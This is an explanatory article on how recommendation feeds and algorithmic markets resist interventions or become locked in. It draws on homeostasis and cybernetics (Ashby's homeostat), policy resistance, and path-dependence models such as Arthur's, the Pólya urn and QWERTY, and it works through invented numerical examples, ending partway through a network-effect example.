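# Lock-in and resistance to change in large algorithmic platforms and markets

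## What lock-in and resistance to change mean

Lock-in and resistance to change are two ways a large system can stay as it is, or go back to what it was, when somebody tries to alter it. Researchers apply the terms to recommendation feeds, search engines, app stores, and markets where programs set prices or trade. In all of these, software makes many small decisions about what people see, buy or pay.

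In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night viewing by promoting clips in which celebrities told people it was time to sleep. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared users randomly assigned to receive the promotion or not, and found that it raised late-night use by about 15 percent. They argue that viewers responded well to the celebrities, and that the recommendation software adjusted to those responses and served a more engaging feed.

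Whether a platform resisted a campaign depends on what "resisted" means. Ecologists had the same problem with "stability". Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, counted 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts and concluded that the general term was too ambiguous to be useful. They proposed that anyone who calls a system stable should name the property meant (such as staying unchanged or returning after a disturbance), the variable, the reference state, the disturbance, and the scales of space and time. They also warned against inferring that a whole system is stable from one stable property. Likewise, saying that a feed resists change means little unless one also states which number held steady, against what, and for how long.

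### Feedback, and what it holds steady

Most explanations of resistance rest on feedback. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, defines a feedback system as a closed loop in which the results of past actions return to the system and control its future action. Self-correcting, or negative, feedback opposes a change. In a toilet cistern, for example, a falling water level lowers a float, which opens a valve, and the water rises again. Self-reinforcing, or positive, feedback enlarges a change. For example, a video with many views ranks higher and so collects more views.

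Both kinds of loop can operate in the same feed. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* describes a reader who clicks on sport and therefore gets more sport. When the reader tires of it and clicks on something else, the click rate for sport drops and the software shows less of it, much as a thermostat turns down the heating. The article also proposes that reinforcing loops in communication generally break or reverse once they reach extremes. It offers this as a proposition for researchers to test, and it acknowledges that some loops did run out of control, with disastrous consequences. In the sleep campaign, if Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the important loop was self-reinforcing. Late-night use went past its old level instead of returning to it.

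Homeostasis is a process in which self-correcting feedback keeps a variable within a range despite disturbances. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word and, as Billman recounts, chose the Greek for "similar" over the Greek for "same" because the variable may move within limits. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby later generalised the idea to machines. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the regulated variable, which feedback holds steady, from the quantities that a system changes to keep it steady. For example, the body has sensors for blood pressure but none that measure heart rate directly. It speeds up or slows down the heart to keep the pressure within its range, so someone who recorded only heart rate would see a system that was constantly changing.

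The distinction between a regulated variable and the means of regulating it matters for platforms. Suppose a regulator bans autoplay and the company complies. If the company's ranking software works to keep viewing time up, it may recover the lost minutes by other means. The ban would then have removed autoplay but left viewing time unchanged, much as heart rate can change while blood pressure stays constant. A platform that does not measure how well its users sleep cannot regulate their sleep, which may get better or worse. Nor is every self-correcting loop homeostatic. Modell and colleagues point out that negative feedback plays a part in the muscle stretch reflex, which has no role in keeping the internal environment constant.

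An optimising system steers towards states that score high on some measure, from many starting points. A simple example is a pricing program that tries various prices and keeps the more profitable ones. A thermostat turns the heating off above a target temperature, whereas for the pricing program more profit is always better. The program may therefore have no fixed value to return to after a disturbance, and may well settle in a new state that scores higher.

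A network effect occurs when a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is worthless to someone who is its only user. A switching cost is the money, time, data or contacts a user loses by moving to a rival. Someone who changes to another make of phone, for example, loses any paid apps that can't be transferred.

### Slowness, resistance, lock-in and entrenchment

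People often confuse these four because they look alike at any one time. In each case, someone has tried to change a system and the system seems much the same.

Slowness means only that a change takes full effect late, without any further push. For example, if an online marketplace halves its commission but most sellers revise their price lists once a season, prices may stay the same for three months and then fall. Identifying slowness therefore requires waiting, which is not always conclusive. In the model that Luo and colleagues use, a recommender can sit in an "inaction zone", where ordinary user behaviour yields too little new information to make an update worthwhile. Such a system could stay unchanged indefinitely and then update at once when a larger signal came in.

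Resistance is the tendency of a system's own reactions to shrink, cancel or reverse the effect of an intervention. Suppose a social network tries to reduce compulsive checking by halving the number of notifications it sends. Visits drop, but over the following weeks the software that chooses the notifications gets better at picking the ones people open, and visits climb back even though the limit is still in force. This differs from a slow system, which has not yet responded to the intervention. A resisting system has typically changed and then returned, although a fast reaction can cancel the effect before anyone measures it.

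Lock-in occurs when a state persists despite a feasible alternative because switching is expensive or difficult, or requires many parties to move together. For example, all the buyers and sellers of second-hand furniture in a town might use one site even though a rival charges half the fee. Everyone might prefer the rival if everyone else used it, but nobody gains by switching alone. The economists Brian Arthur and Paul David established such cases as a subject of study in the 1980s. Distinguishing lock-in from simple preference requires evidence that the alternative would last once people adopted it, such as a similar town where the cheaper site prevailed or a group of traders who switched together and stayed. Without such evidence, the townspeople may simply prefer the site they have.

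Entrenchment is the process by which a system's operation makes the system harder to remove or change later. For example, a chain of shops might hand its pricing to an algorithm. In the first year, the old pricing staff could take the work back within a week. Five years later, they have left, and the chain's contracts with suppliers refer to prices that the algorithm sets. Detecting entrenchment requires comparing how hard the same change would have been on at least two dates. Lock-in can be as strong on the first day as on the last, so a single measurement, however large, is not evidence of entrenchment.

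A system can show several of these at once. An app store might be locked in by network effects and also become more entrenched every year as developers build more of their business around it.

### Apply a change, watch, remove it, watch again

The basic test checks whether an intervention's effect shrinks while it is in force and, separately, whether the system returns to its earlier state after the intervention ends. The invented figures below show late-night viewing on a platform, with the level before the test set at 100. The platform applies a limit that at first reduces viewing to 70, and lifts it after week 4.

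| Pattern | Before | Week 1 (limit on) | Week 4 (limit on) | Week 5 (limit off) | Week 8 (limit off) | Week 30 (limit off) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return without resistance | 100 | 70 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Resistance, then return | 100 | 70 | 96 | 128 | 104 | 100 |
| Persistence that fades | 100 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 76 | 92 |
| Hysteresis | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

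In the top row, the limit has its full effect for as long as it is in place, and viewing goes straight back to 100 when it ends. That return is not resistance, though it is easy to mistake for it, because the effect stopped only when its cause was removed.

In the resistance row, the software adds enough pull each week to close half of the remaining gap between viewing and 100. The gap is 30 in week 1, then 15, 7.5 and 3.75, which puts viewing at 96 after rounding. By the time the limit ends, the software has built up about 28 points of extra pull. Without the limit to offset it, viewing jumps to 128 before it settles. Such an overshoot is good evidence of a compensating loop, and a study that stops on the last day of the intervention will miss it.

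Persistence means that an effect outlasts its cause. In the third row, 5 percent of the gap closes each week, so viewing returns slowly. The effect of the sleep campaign on late-night use faded in roughly this way, from about 14 percent in the campaign week to under 4 percent eight weeks later. Hysteresis is a stronger condition, in which a system does not return to its earlier state when the cause of a change is removed. At week 8 the two rows are only six points apart and could be hard to distinguish in noisy data. Longer observation helps, as does a small nudge. If someone pushes viewing up from 70 to 75, it should sink back to 70 under hysteresis but keep rising under a slow return.

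Even hysteresis does not prove that the platform can return to its old state, because the limit may have driven some users away for good. A stronger push in the opposite direction would help test this. If viewing climbs to 100 and stays there after the push ends, the platform has two states that each hold under the same rules. Ecologists call these alternative stable states. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, note that most studies arguing for such states had used indirect methods, which leave other explanations open. They identify four experimental approaches that they regard as conclusive, all of which test predictions of hysteresis.

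What the experimenter changes also matters. Beisner and colleagues (2003) distinguish two ways for an ecological community to move between states: a shift in a variable such as population density while the environment stays constant, or a change in the underlying conditions. On a platform, paying people to stay away for a month resembles the former, and altering the ranking rule resembles the latter. A field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, tested something close to both. According to *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), participants paid to turn off personalised recommendations for four weeks used the app significantly less afterwards than the control group did. Those paid to give up the app entirely for four weeks showed no significant change in their later use. The smaller apparent effect of the more drastic interruption hints that the size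 of an intervention matters less than which feedback loop it disturbs. This evidence is limited, because a non-significant difference does not show that use returned to its earlier level, and the lower use in the first group may have faded later.

Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) explain that in systems with alternative stable states, gradual changes in conditions may have little effect until they reach a threshold, at which a large shift occurs that might be hard to reverse. If platforms have such thresholds, even ten null results from partial interventions would be weak evidence of what a full intervention would do.

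### Feedback and deliberate defence

Sometimes an intervention fails because people who depend on the system set out to defeat it. This differs from feedback, although the two may produce identical figures. Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, define feedback as people and algorithms reacting to each other in ways that change the algorithms without further involvement from engineers. The bored sports reader is part of such a loop but has no view on how the feed should work. Deliberate defence requires someone who acts to keep an arrangement, or the advantage they get from it, such as an owner who retunes the ranking after a new rule has cost it revenue, or a trade association that goes to court.

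Matias and Wright give an example of resistance from users. In 2012, under pressure from advocacy groups, Instagram changed its algorithm to restrict searches for material on self-harm and eating disorders. Promoters of that material adapted to the restrictions and gained popularity. Ranking by popularity may have helped them, but they were people seeking an audience, and a better-tuned algorithm alone probably would not have stopped them.

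Timing can help distinguish self-correcting feedback from deliberate defence. Feedback responds to a deviation, so it starts after the variable has moved, whereas a firm can lobby against a rule before the rule exists. This test is imperfect because forecasting software can also act early, as the body does when breathing speeds up in anticipation of exercise. Deliberate defence depends on knowing about a change, so an unannounced change should provoke less of it while leaving the feedback intact. It also tends to leave records, such as court filings or a decision to alter the target. A change of target can be mistaken for a failure of the feedback. If a driver sets the cruise control to a higher speed, the car speeds up because the mechanism is working.

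When feedback alone undoes an intervention, the owner can change what the software measures or rewards, and may be glad to. But if the owner undoes it, advice on software design won't help, and the remedy has to change the owner's incentives or legal duties.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

People concerned with the long-term future study lock-in and resistance to change because a bad arrangement that becomes permanent does harm for as long as it lasts, while a reversible one does harm only until people undo it. This makes the period before an arrangement becomes permanent unusually valuable. The claim that platforms and algorithmic markets could ever produce permanence on that scale is much stronger than the claim that they are hard to reform, and evidence that they are hard to reform does not automatically support it.

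The evidence on lock-in includes mathematical models, simulations and randomised experiments. A mathematical model can establish that a given feedback loop would produce lock-in under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Simulations let a researcher rerun the same history hundreds of times with small changes, which is impossible with a real market, but the simulated users follow rules the researcher wrote. Randomised experiments are the best evidence of cause and effect on a real platform, but they usually cover a fraction of the users for some weeks, and the control group is seldom fully isolated from the treatment. Luo and colleagues note that a recommender that pools data across users may pass part of an effect on to the control group, making the measured difference too small.

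When a platform changes a rule for everybody, observers see how the whole system reacts, including rivals and advertisers, but they have no group still under the old rule for comparison. Scheffer and Carpenter concluded that field observations of ecosystems can hint at alternative stable states, but that diagnosing them also requires experiments and models. There is little reason to think that markets are easier to read. Legal remedies are the rarest evidence and in one respect the most informative, because a court or regulator can impose a change that the owner would never have tried voluntarily. However, the owner usually designs the means of compliance, so a remedy may achieve little because the lock-in is strong or because the compliance is poor, and observers cannot tell which from market shares alone.

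## Homeostasis models of how systems return to their old state

The oldest explanation of why a system returns to its earlier state comes from physiology. In the 1860s, the French physiologist Claude Bernard proposed that the body keeps its internal environment steady whatever happens outside. Walter Cannon developed this idea and coined the term "homeostasis", in 1926 according to the medical reference work StatPearls. In a passage reproduced by the online encyclopedia Citizendium, he wrote that the body's methods of staying steady might be "suggestive for other kinds of organization".

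In the 1940s, mathematicians and engineers took up the idea as part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, argue that the cyberneticists narrowed Bernard's and Cannon's broad view of regulation to negative feedback. The narrow version has the advantage of being easy to calculate with.

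### How much of a push survives

In the simplest feedback law, the correction equals the gap between the target and the current value, multiplied by a fixed strength. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this law in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, which argues that developers should design AI agents on cybernetic principles.

Suppose people on a video platform watch for 100 minutes a day, and the platform's software corrects towards 100. A new rule would cut viewing by 10 minutes if nothing reacted. Call this push d, the strength of the correction G, and the gap that remains e. The correction is −G × e, so:

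e = d − G × e, and therefore e = d / (1 + G)

With d = −10 and G = 4, the remaining gap is −2, so viewing settles at 98. That gap produces a correction of +8. A loop like this never closes the gap completely, because without a gap there would be no correction.

Other loops accumulate correction. The software in the earlier table of viewing patterns, for example, adds half of the remaining gap each week to the correction already in place. With such a loop, the effect of a push of −10 decays to zero while the rule is still in force, but the built-up correction makes viewing overshoot when the rule ends. A proportional correction that acts at once would then disappear along with the gap, so viewing moves from 98 to 100 and stops.

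Real correctors can also correct only so much. A platform, for example, can send only so many notifications before people switch them off. If the total correction cannot exceed 6, a push of −10 leaves the system at least 4 below its old state, however the loop works.

| Push | Proportional, G = 4 | Accumulating | Proportional, capped at 6 | Accumulating, capped at 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
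| −5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −10 | −2 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| −20 | −4 | 0 | −14 | −14 |

With G = 4, the proportional loop reaches its cap at a push of 7.5 minutes, and each further minute of push reduces viewing by a full minute. A push of 5 minutes reduces viewing by 1 minute, while a push of 20 reduces it by 14, not the 4 that extrapolating from the smaller push would predict. Small interventions can therefore have little or no effect on a platform where large ones work.

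A stronger correction makes pushing on the output less effective and changing the system's target more effective. Suppose viewing would stay at 100 without any correction, and the owner lowers the target from 100 to 90. With G = 4, viewing settles at 92, a fall of 8, whereas a push of the same size moved it by only 2. If the correction accumulates without a cap, viewing settles at the new target of 90, and a push has no lasting effect.

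### A machine that rewired itself

All this assumes that the correction works in the right direction. W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how an animal or a machine could recover when the correction works in the wrong one. He began with what he called essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for an organism to survive. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he gives the example of a mouse escaping from a cat. The mouse can change posture or even lose an ear and survive, but some other changes take it out of the set of states that count as living.

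Ashby's notebooks first mention a machine for demonstrating this in November 1946, according to the British Library (2016), which describes the finished "homeostat" as bulky and built from military surplus parts. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and it worked as follows:

1. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to how far its own magnet had moved from the centre.
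2. The incoming currents pushed the receiving unit's magnet. Settings inside the unit determined the direction and strength of each push.
3. Under some settings the magnets came to rest at the centre and returned there if someone displaced them. Under others, each movement enlarged the next and the magnets swung away.
4. When a magnet swung too far, a stepping switch changed the settings at random. If the new ones also failed, the switch moved again, and it stopped only when the magnets stayed within bounds.

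Ashby called this ultrastability. A fast loop corrects ordinary disturbances, and a slower one changes the fast loop's settings when it fails. He compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected backwards to an aircraft's controls. An ordinary automatic pilot would keep making every roll worse. An ultrastable one would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would trigger new settings until one of them levelled the plane.

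In one test, Ashby reversed the effect of one unit on another by hand. This made the magnets unstable, and the switch changed settings until it reached one that reversed a different connection and so cancelled his change. In another, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine again became unstable, then settled into a new balance. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable once more because its new settings depended on the fibre.

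A slow loop of this kind could explain how a company recovers the viewing it loses to a ban on autoplay. The glass fibre also suggests that ending an intervention can itself disturb the system. For example, a company that has rebuilt its feed around a limit on notifications may need to rebuild it again when the limit is removed. Ashby's switch searched blindly, and things got worse before they got better. It could not find a stable setting if none existed, and it never changed the bounds themselves. Wang and colleagues describe a slow loop that does revise the bounds, which for a platform would mean accepting less viewing instead of finding new ways to recover it.

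### Variety against variety

Ashby explained his law of requisite variety, which limits what any regulator can do, as a game between a disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table. R sees the choice and picks a column, aiming for the same outcome every time. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome.

Suppose no column contains the same outcome twice, so that no reply works equally well against two different disturbances. To keep the outcome the same, R must change columns every time D changes rows. If D has nine rows and R has three columns, R can produce the same outcome for at most three rows before it has to repeat a column and get a different outcome, so there will be at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. Ashby's phrase for this effect is "variety can destroy variety", and with variety measured in logarithms, the minimum variety of outcomes is the variety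 of D minus the variety of R.

The law makes the cap in the earlier example less arbitrary. A feed that can change its ranking, notifications, autoplay and layout has more replies available than one that can change only its ranking, so it can absorb more kinds of intervention. A rule that removes several of these options at once leaves it with fewer replies. But the law assumes that no reply works against two different disturbances, and Ashby recognised simpler defences. He contrasted a fencer, who must answer each thrust with the right parry, and a tortoise, whose shell stops most blows without distinguishing between them. A flat legal limit on daily viewing would be more like the shell, because a regulator that could enforce it wouldn't need to anticipate every design the company might try.

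Ashby also pointed out that a good regulator keeps the disturbances it resists from showing in the thing it regulates. If a water bath stays at a constant temperature despite cold draughts, for example, its temperature record contains no information about the draughts. Researchers who study only a platform's viewing figures could therefore miss a strong correcting loop. They would have to look at what the platform was varying to keep the figures level, such as the number of notifications it sent.

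### Several people pulling one quantity

The models so far have one regulator responding to one disturbance, but in a society many people may be trying to regulate the same thing. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, calls resistance to change "policy resistance" and describes how other people, pursuing their own goals, act to restore the balance that a policy has upset.

In *Thinking in Systems* (2008), the environmental scientist Donella Meadows explains that a system can return to its old state when several parties pull one quantity towards different goals. Each pulls harder when the quantity moves away from its own goal. One of her examples is Romania, whose government banned most abortions in 1966 to raise the birth rate. The rate rose steeply, then fell back towards its earlier level over the following years as women resorted to illegal abortions, which killed many of them.

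An invented example shows why such contests can use up so much effort. A platform pulls daily viewing towards 100 minutes with strength 4, and parents' groups pull it towards 40 with strength 1. If nothing else affects viewing, it settles at 88 minutes, the average of the two targets weighted by strength. When the parents double their efforts, viewing falls to 80, but it returns to 88 when the platform doubles its own. Both sides are then working twice as hard for the original result, and if the parents give up, viewing rises to 100. Meadows recommended that the parties ease off together or find a goal they share.

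Sterman puts more weight on misunderstanding. He describes a classroom game in which players run a simple supply chain for beer, each with one customer and one supplier. Their average costs are ten times higher than necessary, even though no player is trying to defeat another. Sterman (2002), in *System Dynamics*, traces swings in such systems partly to delays in correcting loops. If the software in the weekly example above works from week-old figures, the gap runs −10, −10, −5, 0, +2.5, +2.5 before it dies away. An evaluator would then report that the rule was a complete success if they measured viewing in the second week, but that it had backfired if they measured in the fifth.

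The homeostasis model explains only some of Sterman's examples of policies that disappointed. Low-nicotine cigarettes fit the model because smokers make up for the missing nicotine by taking longer and more frequent drags. Levees don't fit because they encourage people to build on flood plains, and the damage from floods then grows past its old level, with nothing holding it steady.

### Steady states that nobody chose

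A quantity can also stay steady without anyone having set a target. The standard example is Daisyworld, a model that Andrew Watson and James Lovelock published in 1983 to defend Lovelock's hypothesis that life helps regulate conditions on Earth. In the model, black and white daisies reflect different amounts of light, and the competition between them regulates the temperature (Oka, Abe and Ikegami, 2014, *Dynamic Homeostasis in Packet Switching Networks*).

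The imaginary planet has a sun that slowly brightens. Black daisies absorb light and warm their surroundings, while white ones reflect it and cool them. Both grow best at the same moderate temperature. Under a weak sun the black daisies are closer to that temperature, so they spread and warm the planet. As the sun strengthens, the black daisies overheat, the white ones spread, and the planet cools. This keeps the temperature suitable for daisies over a wide range of sunlight, even though each daisy responds only to its own surroundings. The correction has a limit, because the sun eventually becomes too strong even for a planet full of white daisies. They die and the temperature jumps. The model then shows hysteresis, since the sun has to dim well below the level that killed the daisies before they can grow back.

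Daisyworld shows only that a system can regulate itself without a designed target. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how colour affects temperature and how temperature affects growth. If black daisies had thrived in heat and white ones in cold, the same competition would have made the warming worse. A market that regulates itself in this way has no target to change, so a reformer would have to change the rules under which individual buyers and sellers gain or lose.

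Internet traffic is an engineered example of decentralised control. Data travels in packets, and each sender limits how many it has in transit at once. This limit, the congestion window, grows as acknowledgements arrive and halves when a packet is lost. Oka and colleagues simulated 30 computers in a line, with 30 streams of traffic crossing it, and varied how much of the time the senders were active. In each run of 10,000 simulated seconds, they disturbed the network 99 times by adding packets for 10 seconds each time.

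The researchers measured the share of sent packets that the network delivered. It stayed between 98 and 100 percent at every load, and the extra packets barely changed it. As the load rose, the windows went from steady values to regular cycles and then to what looked like chaos. Under light traffic the old sending pattern returned after each disturbance, but under heavy traffic the researchers could not easily tell whether it had. Changes in the windows thus kept the share of delivered packets steady.

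The results do not fully support Oka and colleagues' claim that this is an example of Ashby's law. The number of distinct window patterns rose along with the number of lost packets, so the extra variety may be as much a symptom of congestion as a defence against it. They also report no run with the congestion control switched off, which would have shown how much it contributed. Finally, a high delivery share does not rule out slow service, because senders that transmit more slowly lose few packets but keep their users waiting.

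### Whether the model can be wrong

The most serious objection to calling a society or a market homeostatic is that the term may be a metaphor that fits any outcome. A failed reform can be described as the system resisting, and a successful one as the system finding a new balance. Ashby himself was open to this criticism. He claimed that all isolated systems governed by fixed laws move towards equilibria that are "exceptionally resistant". *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online essay, calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems never settle. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson, 2013) describes a related result of Ashby's, that almost any system that tends towards some state counts as self-organising if the observer decides to call that state "organised". Calling a system self-organising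 therefore explains very little about it.

The social theorist Jon Elster made a deeper version of this criticism in the late 1970s and 1980s, chiefly against Marxist writers. A functional explanation accounts for an institution by its benefits, as when someone says that divisions among workers persist because they help employers. Elster argued that a benefit explains an institution only if it helps keep the institution going through a chain of causes that the writer can describe. In biology, natural selection supplies that chain, but he thought social scientists usually had nothing comparable. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen answered that people can have good evidence that something exists because of its benefits before they know the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. Cohen may be right in principle, but his kind of evidence requires many comparable cases, some with the benefit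 and some without, and there are only a few very large platforms.

"The feed never changes because that suits advertisers" is a functional explanation, and Elster's criticism applies to it as it stands. A homeostasis model can answer the criticism by naming three parts: a sensor that registers the deviation, a target, and a corrector that acts on the difference. Competition can supply all three in a market, since a shopkeeper who raises prices sees sales fall and may lower prices again. Naming the parts makes the claim testable. The correction should stop if the sensor stops working, and the explanation is wrong if the variable recovers while the supposed corrector does nothing.

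### The test applied to a recommendation feed

Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, describe the loop in a typical video feed. Software puts a small part of the available material into a queue, shows the viewer the next item, records the response, and reorders the queue accordingly. It mostly uses measures related, directly or indirectly, to time spent. They add that companies first test nearly every product change on small groups of users, generally to see whether it raises engagement. If viewing recovers after an intervention, at least three loops might be responsible.

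| Loop | Sensor | Target | Corrector | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking software | Record of what each person watches | None fixed: more is better | Order of the queue | Viewing recovers just as fast when engineers freeze the ranking |
| Product team | Trials on small groups of users | The company's growth goals | Keeping or dropping features | Viewing recovers before the team has changed anything |
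| Users | Boredom or tiredness | A habitual amount of entertainment | Opening or closing the app | Viewing recovers only if the ranking can adjust |

The ranking software is not homeostatic in the strict sense because, like other optimising systems, it has no fixed level to return to. It should therefore reverse a fall in viewing but keep a rise. The sleep campaign on the Chinese video platform, which raised late-night viewing, fits that pattern. The most direct test would be to raise viewing for one random group of users, lower it for another, and see whether both return to their old levels at the same speed.

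The product team resembles Ashby's slow loop, since it discards changes that lower the measure and keeps those that don't, although engineers choose what to try, which his switch did not do. Retraining the ranking model on users' recent behaviour complicates the comparison, because the corrector itself then changes as it works. The users' loop matters most for policy. If people want a certain amount of entertainment each evening, changes to the ranking may alter what they watch but not how long they watch. A similar mechanism might help explain cases such as Facebook's policy against vaccine misinformation, if people who wanted the material went looking for what remained.

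### Giving the system something else to regulate

In the model, interventions work best when they change the target, exceed the corrector's capacity, or remove several correctors together. Lubin and Gilbert propose changing the target. Platforms would measure harms as well as engagement, such as damage to mental health and to trust between people, and use these measures to limit what the software may do. The new loop would act as a "breaker" when the pursuit of engagement was hurting a group of users.

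Lubin and Gilbert distinguish three loops that such a system needs. Large platforms already have an "experience" loop, which follows how people use the product, and, largely implicitly, a "standards" loop, which concerns its wider effects on society. They lack a "goals" loop, which would set explicit bounds on those social effects. They already have much of what they would need to build one, since they can survey their users and run randomised trials. A company could add a two-question screening test for depression, or the standard question about whether most people can be trusted, to trials it already planned to run. It might compare all the changes made in a quarter with the previous version, so that no single feature would have to pass as long as the total effect was not harmful. Lubin and Gilbert insist that the companies should not choose the measures themselves.

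In this model, the engagement loop receives information after every video and the survey loop perhaps four times a year, so the software could do a good deal of harm before the limit took effect, and late corrections might overshoot. If wellbeing is just another quantity to trade against engagement, the two loops will work against each other, as the platform and the parents do, and the stronger will usually determine the outcome. A binding limit avoids that conflict, but someone must have the power to enforce it. Lubin and Gilbert favour outside oversight, and note that many employees who worked on such safeguards inside companies later left, not always voluntarily.

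Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies similar reasoning to regulators. He argues that because companies adapt to any rule, governments should treat each rule as a disturbance, monitor its effects, and revise it as companies respond. He presents no data, and he does not consider that companies have less reason to rebuild their products around a rule they expect to change soon. Neither approach can correct harm that goes unmeasured, and Lubin and Gilbert expect that many of the groups at risk will be impossible to measure.

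## Path-dependence models of how systems get stuck

Path-dependence models address how a system reached one state when others were available, and why it may stay there although nobody defends it. Homeostasis models take the state as given and explain why the system returns to it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) describes an island where everyone acquires a car at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no preference, so at first some use the left and others the right. Once one side happens to get well ahead, everyone has a strong reason to join it. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and a dog running into the road might have settled it. Afterwards, small payments to individual drivers would probably not get them to switch.

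### A queue of buyers

Arthur's formal model has two new technologies, A and B, and an endless queue of buyers who arrive in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each buys whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Under increasing returns, each sale makes that technology worth more to later buyers, for example because engineers learn from its use and improve it.

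Suppose A's admirers initially value it 4.5 points above B, B's admirers value B 1.5 points above A, and each sale of a product raises its value to later buyers by 1 point. Each buyer is equally likely to be of either type. While sales are close, everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead moves up or down by one at random. Once A is 2 sales ahead, its lead outweighs the preference of B's admirers, and every later buyer chooses A. Once B is 5 ahead, every later buyer chooses B. Arthur calls these limits absorbing barriers, and A's lead is certain to reach one of them eventually. With these numbers, lock-in takes ten sales on average. A wins five times in seven because its admirers are harder to convert, and B wins the other two with the same products and the same kinds of buyer.

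Diminishing returns work against lock-in. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In Arthur's model, buyers then switch away from whichever technology gets too far ahead, so the market tends towards an even split regardless of which buyers came first.

Under increasing returns, the worse technology may win even if all buyers are alike. Suppose A is worth 10 points at first and gains 1 with each sale, while B is worth 8 and gains 2. Each buyer chooses A because it is worth more at the time, so B never makes the sales that would improve it. After 20 sales A is worth 30, but B would have been worth 48 after the same number. A government could have prevented this at the start by subsidizing B with little more than 2 points in total. If it waits until A has made 20 sales, it must pay the next buyer more than 22 points to choose B, and about 132 in total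 before buyers choose B unaided.

Arthur therefore advised governments that clearly favoured one technology to act at the outset. Once another technology dominates, a small subsidy for their favourite does nothing, and a large one may drive out the dominant technology. He acknowledged that governments often can't tell which technology will prove better, and that exploring many is expensive.

Arthur's model depends on returns that keep increasing. He notes that both technologies can survive if returns level off. In his model, buyers also cannot wait, switch later or act on forecasts of what others will do, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. The model fits platforms only loosely, because their users can leave and they have owners.

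### Balls in an urn

Arthur worked with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski on a more general version of this process, based on the Pólya urn. In the simple Pólya urn, someone starts with one red ball and one blue, draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After any number of draws, every possible number of added red balls is equally likely. After two draws, for example, the chances of having added zero, one or two red balls are each one in three. As the draws continue, the share of red balls settles down, and it is equally likely to settle near 10, 50 or 90 percent.

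So popularity that feeds on itself does not necessarily produce a monopoly. That depends on how strongly a lead affects the next choice.

| Chance of drawing a colour is proportional to | Chance of red with 60 red and 40 blue | Long-run result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The square root of its count | 55% | An even split |
| Its count (the simple urn) | 60% | A stable share that nobody can predict |
| The square of its count | 69% | One colour approaches 100% |

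These urns also respond differently to intervention. Suppose an urn holds 600 red balls and 400 blue, and someone adds 100 blue ones. In the square-root urn, this makes no difference in the long run. In the simple urn, red's expected final share falls from 60 percent to about 55 and stays there. In the squared urn, red will almost certainly still take over, but if 300 blue balls had been added, blue almost certainly would have. An observer who knows only that popular items attract more users cannot tell which response to expect.

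### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), applied this reasoning to the typewriter. In the late 1860s and early 1870s, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to stop the type bars from jamming. Mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon offered designs without type bars, which removed the original reason for the layout, and some had a better keyboard. The ten letters in the home row of the "Ideal" layout could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY.

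David's explanation begins with the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, which its inventors had adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. He identifies three conditions for the lock-in that followed. The first is technical interrelatedness, since a typewriter is of little use without a typist who knows its layout. The second is economies of scale across the system. More QWERTY typists made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, which gave the next typist a reason to learn QWERTY. The third is that investments were hard to reverse. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. Employers had little incentive to pay for retraining because a typist could take the new skill to another employer.

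David concluded that competition had standardised the typewriter industry on "the wrong system". His evidence was the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. Its users held most of the typing speed records, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He added that one case could not show how common such outcomes are.

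### Why users may stay with the worse service

In the 1980s, the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled network effects. Each buyer has to guess how many others will choose the same product or a compatible one, and a product can win because people expect it to. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility with their rivals, while firms with small ones tend to favour it. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer later surveyed research on network effects and switching costs. When these costs are high, firms often use low prices to win new customers, then charge them more once they are committed.

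An invented example combines the two effects. An incumbent platform has quality 5 and an entrant has quality 7. Each also gives its users a network benefit of 10 times its share of all users. If the incumbent's share is x, then:

value of the incumbent = 5 + 10x

value of the entrant = 7 + 10(1 − x)

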